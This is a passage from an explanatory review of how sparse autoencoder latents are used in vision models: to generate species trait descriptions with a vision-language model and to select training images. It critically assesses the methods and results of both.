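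For each species, they calculated each latent's share of all strong activations. They kept a latent if its share passed a threshold in both the species and its genus and was higher in the species. They then drew boxes around the regions where each remaining latent was active in three images and asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, what the boxed parts had in common. This produced a dataset of about 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images.

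Boxes raised the average rating of the descriptions from 3.15 to 3.91 out of 5. With 30 descriptions per method, that gap is too large to be noise, but the paper's own authors did the rating. The paper also has no control with randomly placed boxes, so some of the gain may come from asking the model about one part instead of the whole animal.

The ratings reward correct descriptions, even if they would fit many species. Two of the published examples give the same description, "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented," for the spiders *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola*, so it doesn't help anyone tell the two species apart.

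This may explain why the descriptions added so little to a classifier. Pahuja and colleagues fine-tuned BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, and tested it on field photographs of insects. Fine-tuning with species names alone raised accuracy from 34.8% to 39.6%, and adding traits raised it only to 39.9%.

Some latents combine traits, such as "elongated" and "thin", and the language model then can't describe them separately. When a trait is instead split across several latents, the filter can drop it, because the threshold applies to each latent's share of activations. At a threshold of 0.3%, a leg latent with 1% of a species' activations would pass, but ten narrower leg latents with 0.1% each would all fail. In practice, raising the threshold from 0.3% to 1% reduced the output for 1,000 images from 7,897 descriptions to 20.

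### Choosing training images

Latents can also guide a decision without anyone naming them. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, used them to choose which images a classifier should train on in each pass through the data. They trained an SAE on CLIP embeddings and gave every image two scores. The first adds up the common latents active on the image, with less weight for those that occur in many classes. The second favours rare latents:

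$$\text{Div}(i) = \sum_{j \text{ active on } i} \frac{1}{\text{number of images on which } j \text{ is active}}$$

Early in training, the selection favours images with common latents, and later it shifts towards images with rare ones. A penalty lowers an image's score each time it is chosen, so that the selection varies.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 79.1% accuracy, the same as when trained on all the data. Using rotation without the latents gave 78.1%, and using the latents without the rotation penalty gave 76.4%. The latents therefore seem to add about one percentage point, and rotation matters more.

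On ImageNet, training on a chosen 30% of the images in each pass gave 73.8%, compared with 73.1% for training on all of them. Zhou and colleagues added passes to keep the total number of training examples processed the same, so choosing images improved the result but did not reduce computation.

A latent may be rare only because the SAE has split common content into narrower categories. Suppose 1,000 images show dogs and the SAE has one latent for all of them. That latent adds 0.001 to each image's diversity score. If the SAE instead has a separate latent for each of ten breeds, with 100 images per breed, the same images each gain 0.01. An exact duplicate of a latent would also double its contribution, so the selection partly depends on how the SAE happened to divide its dictionary.
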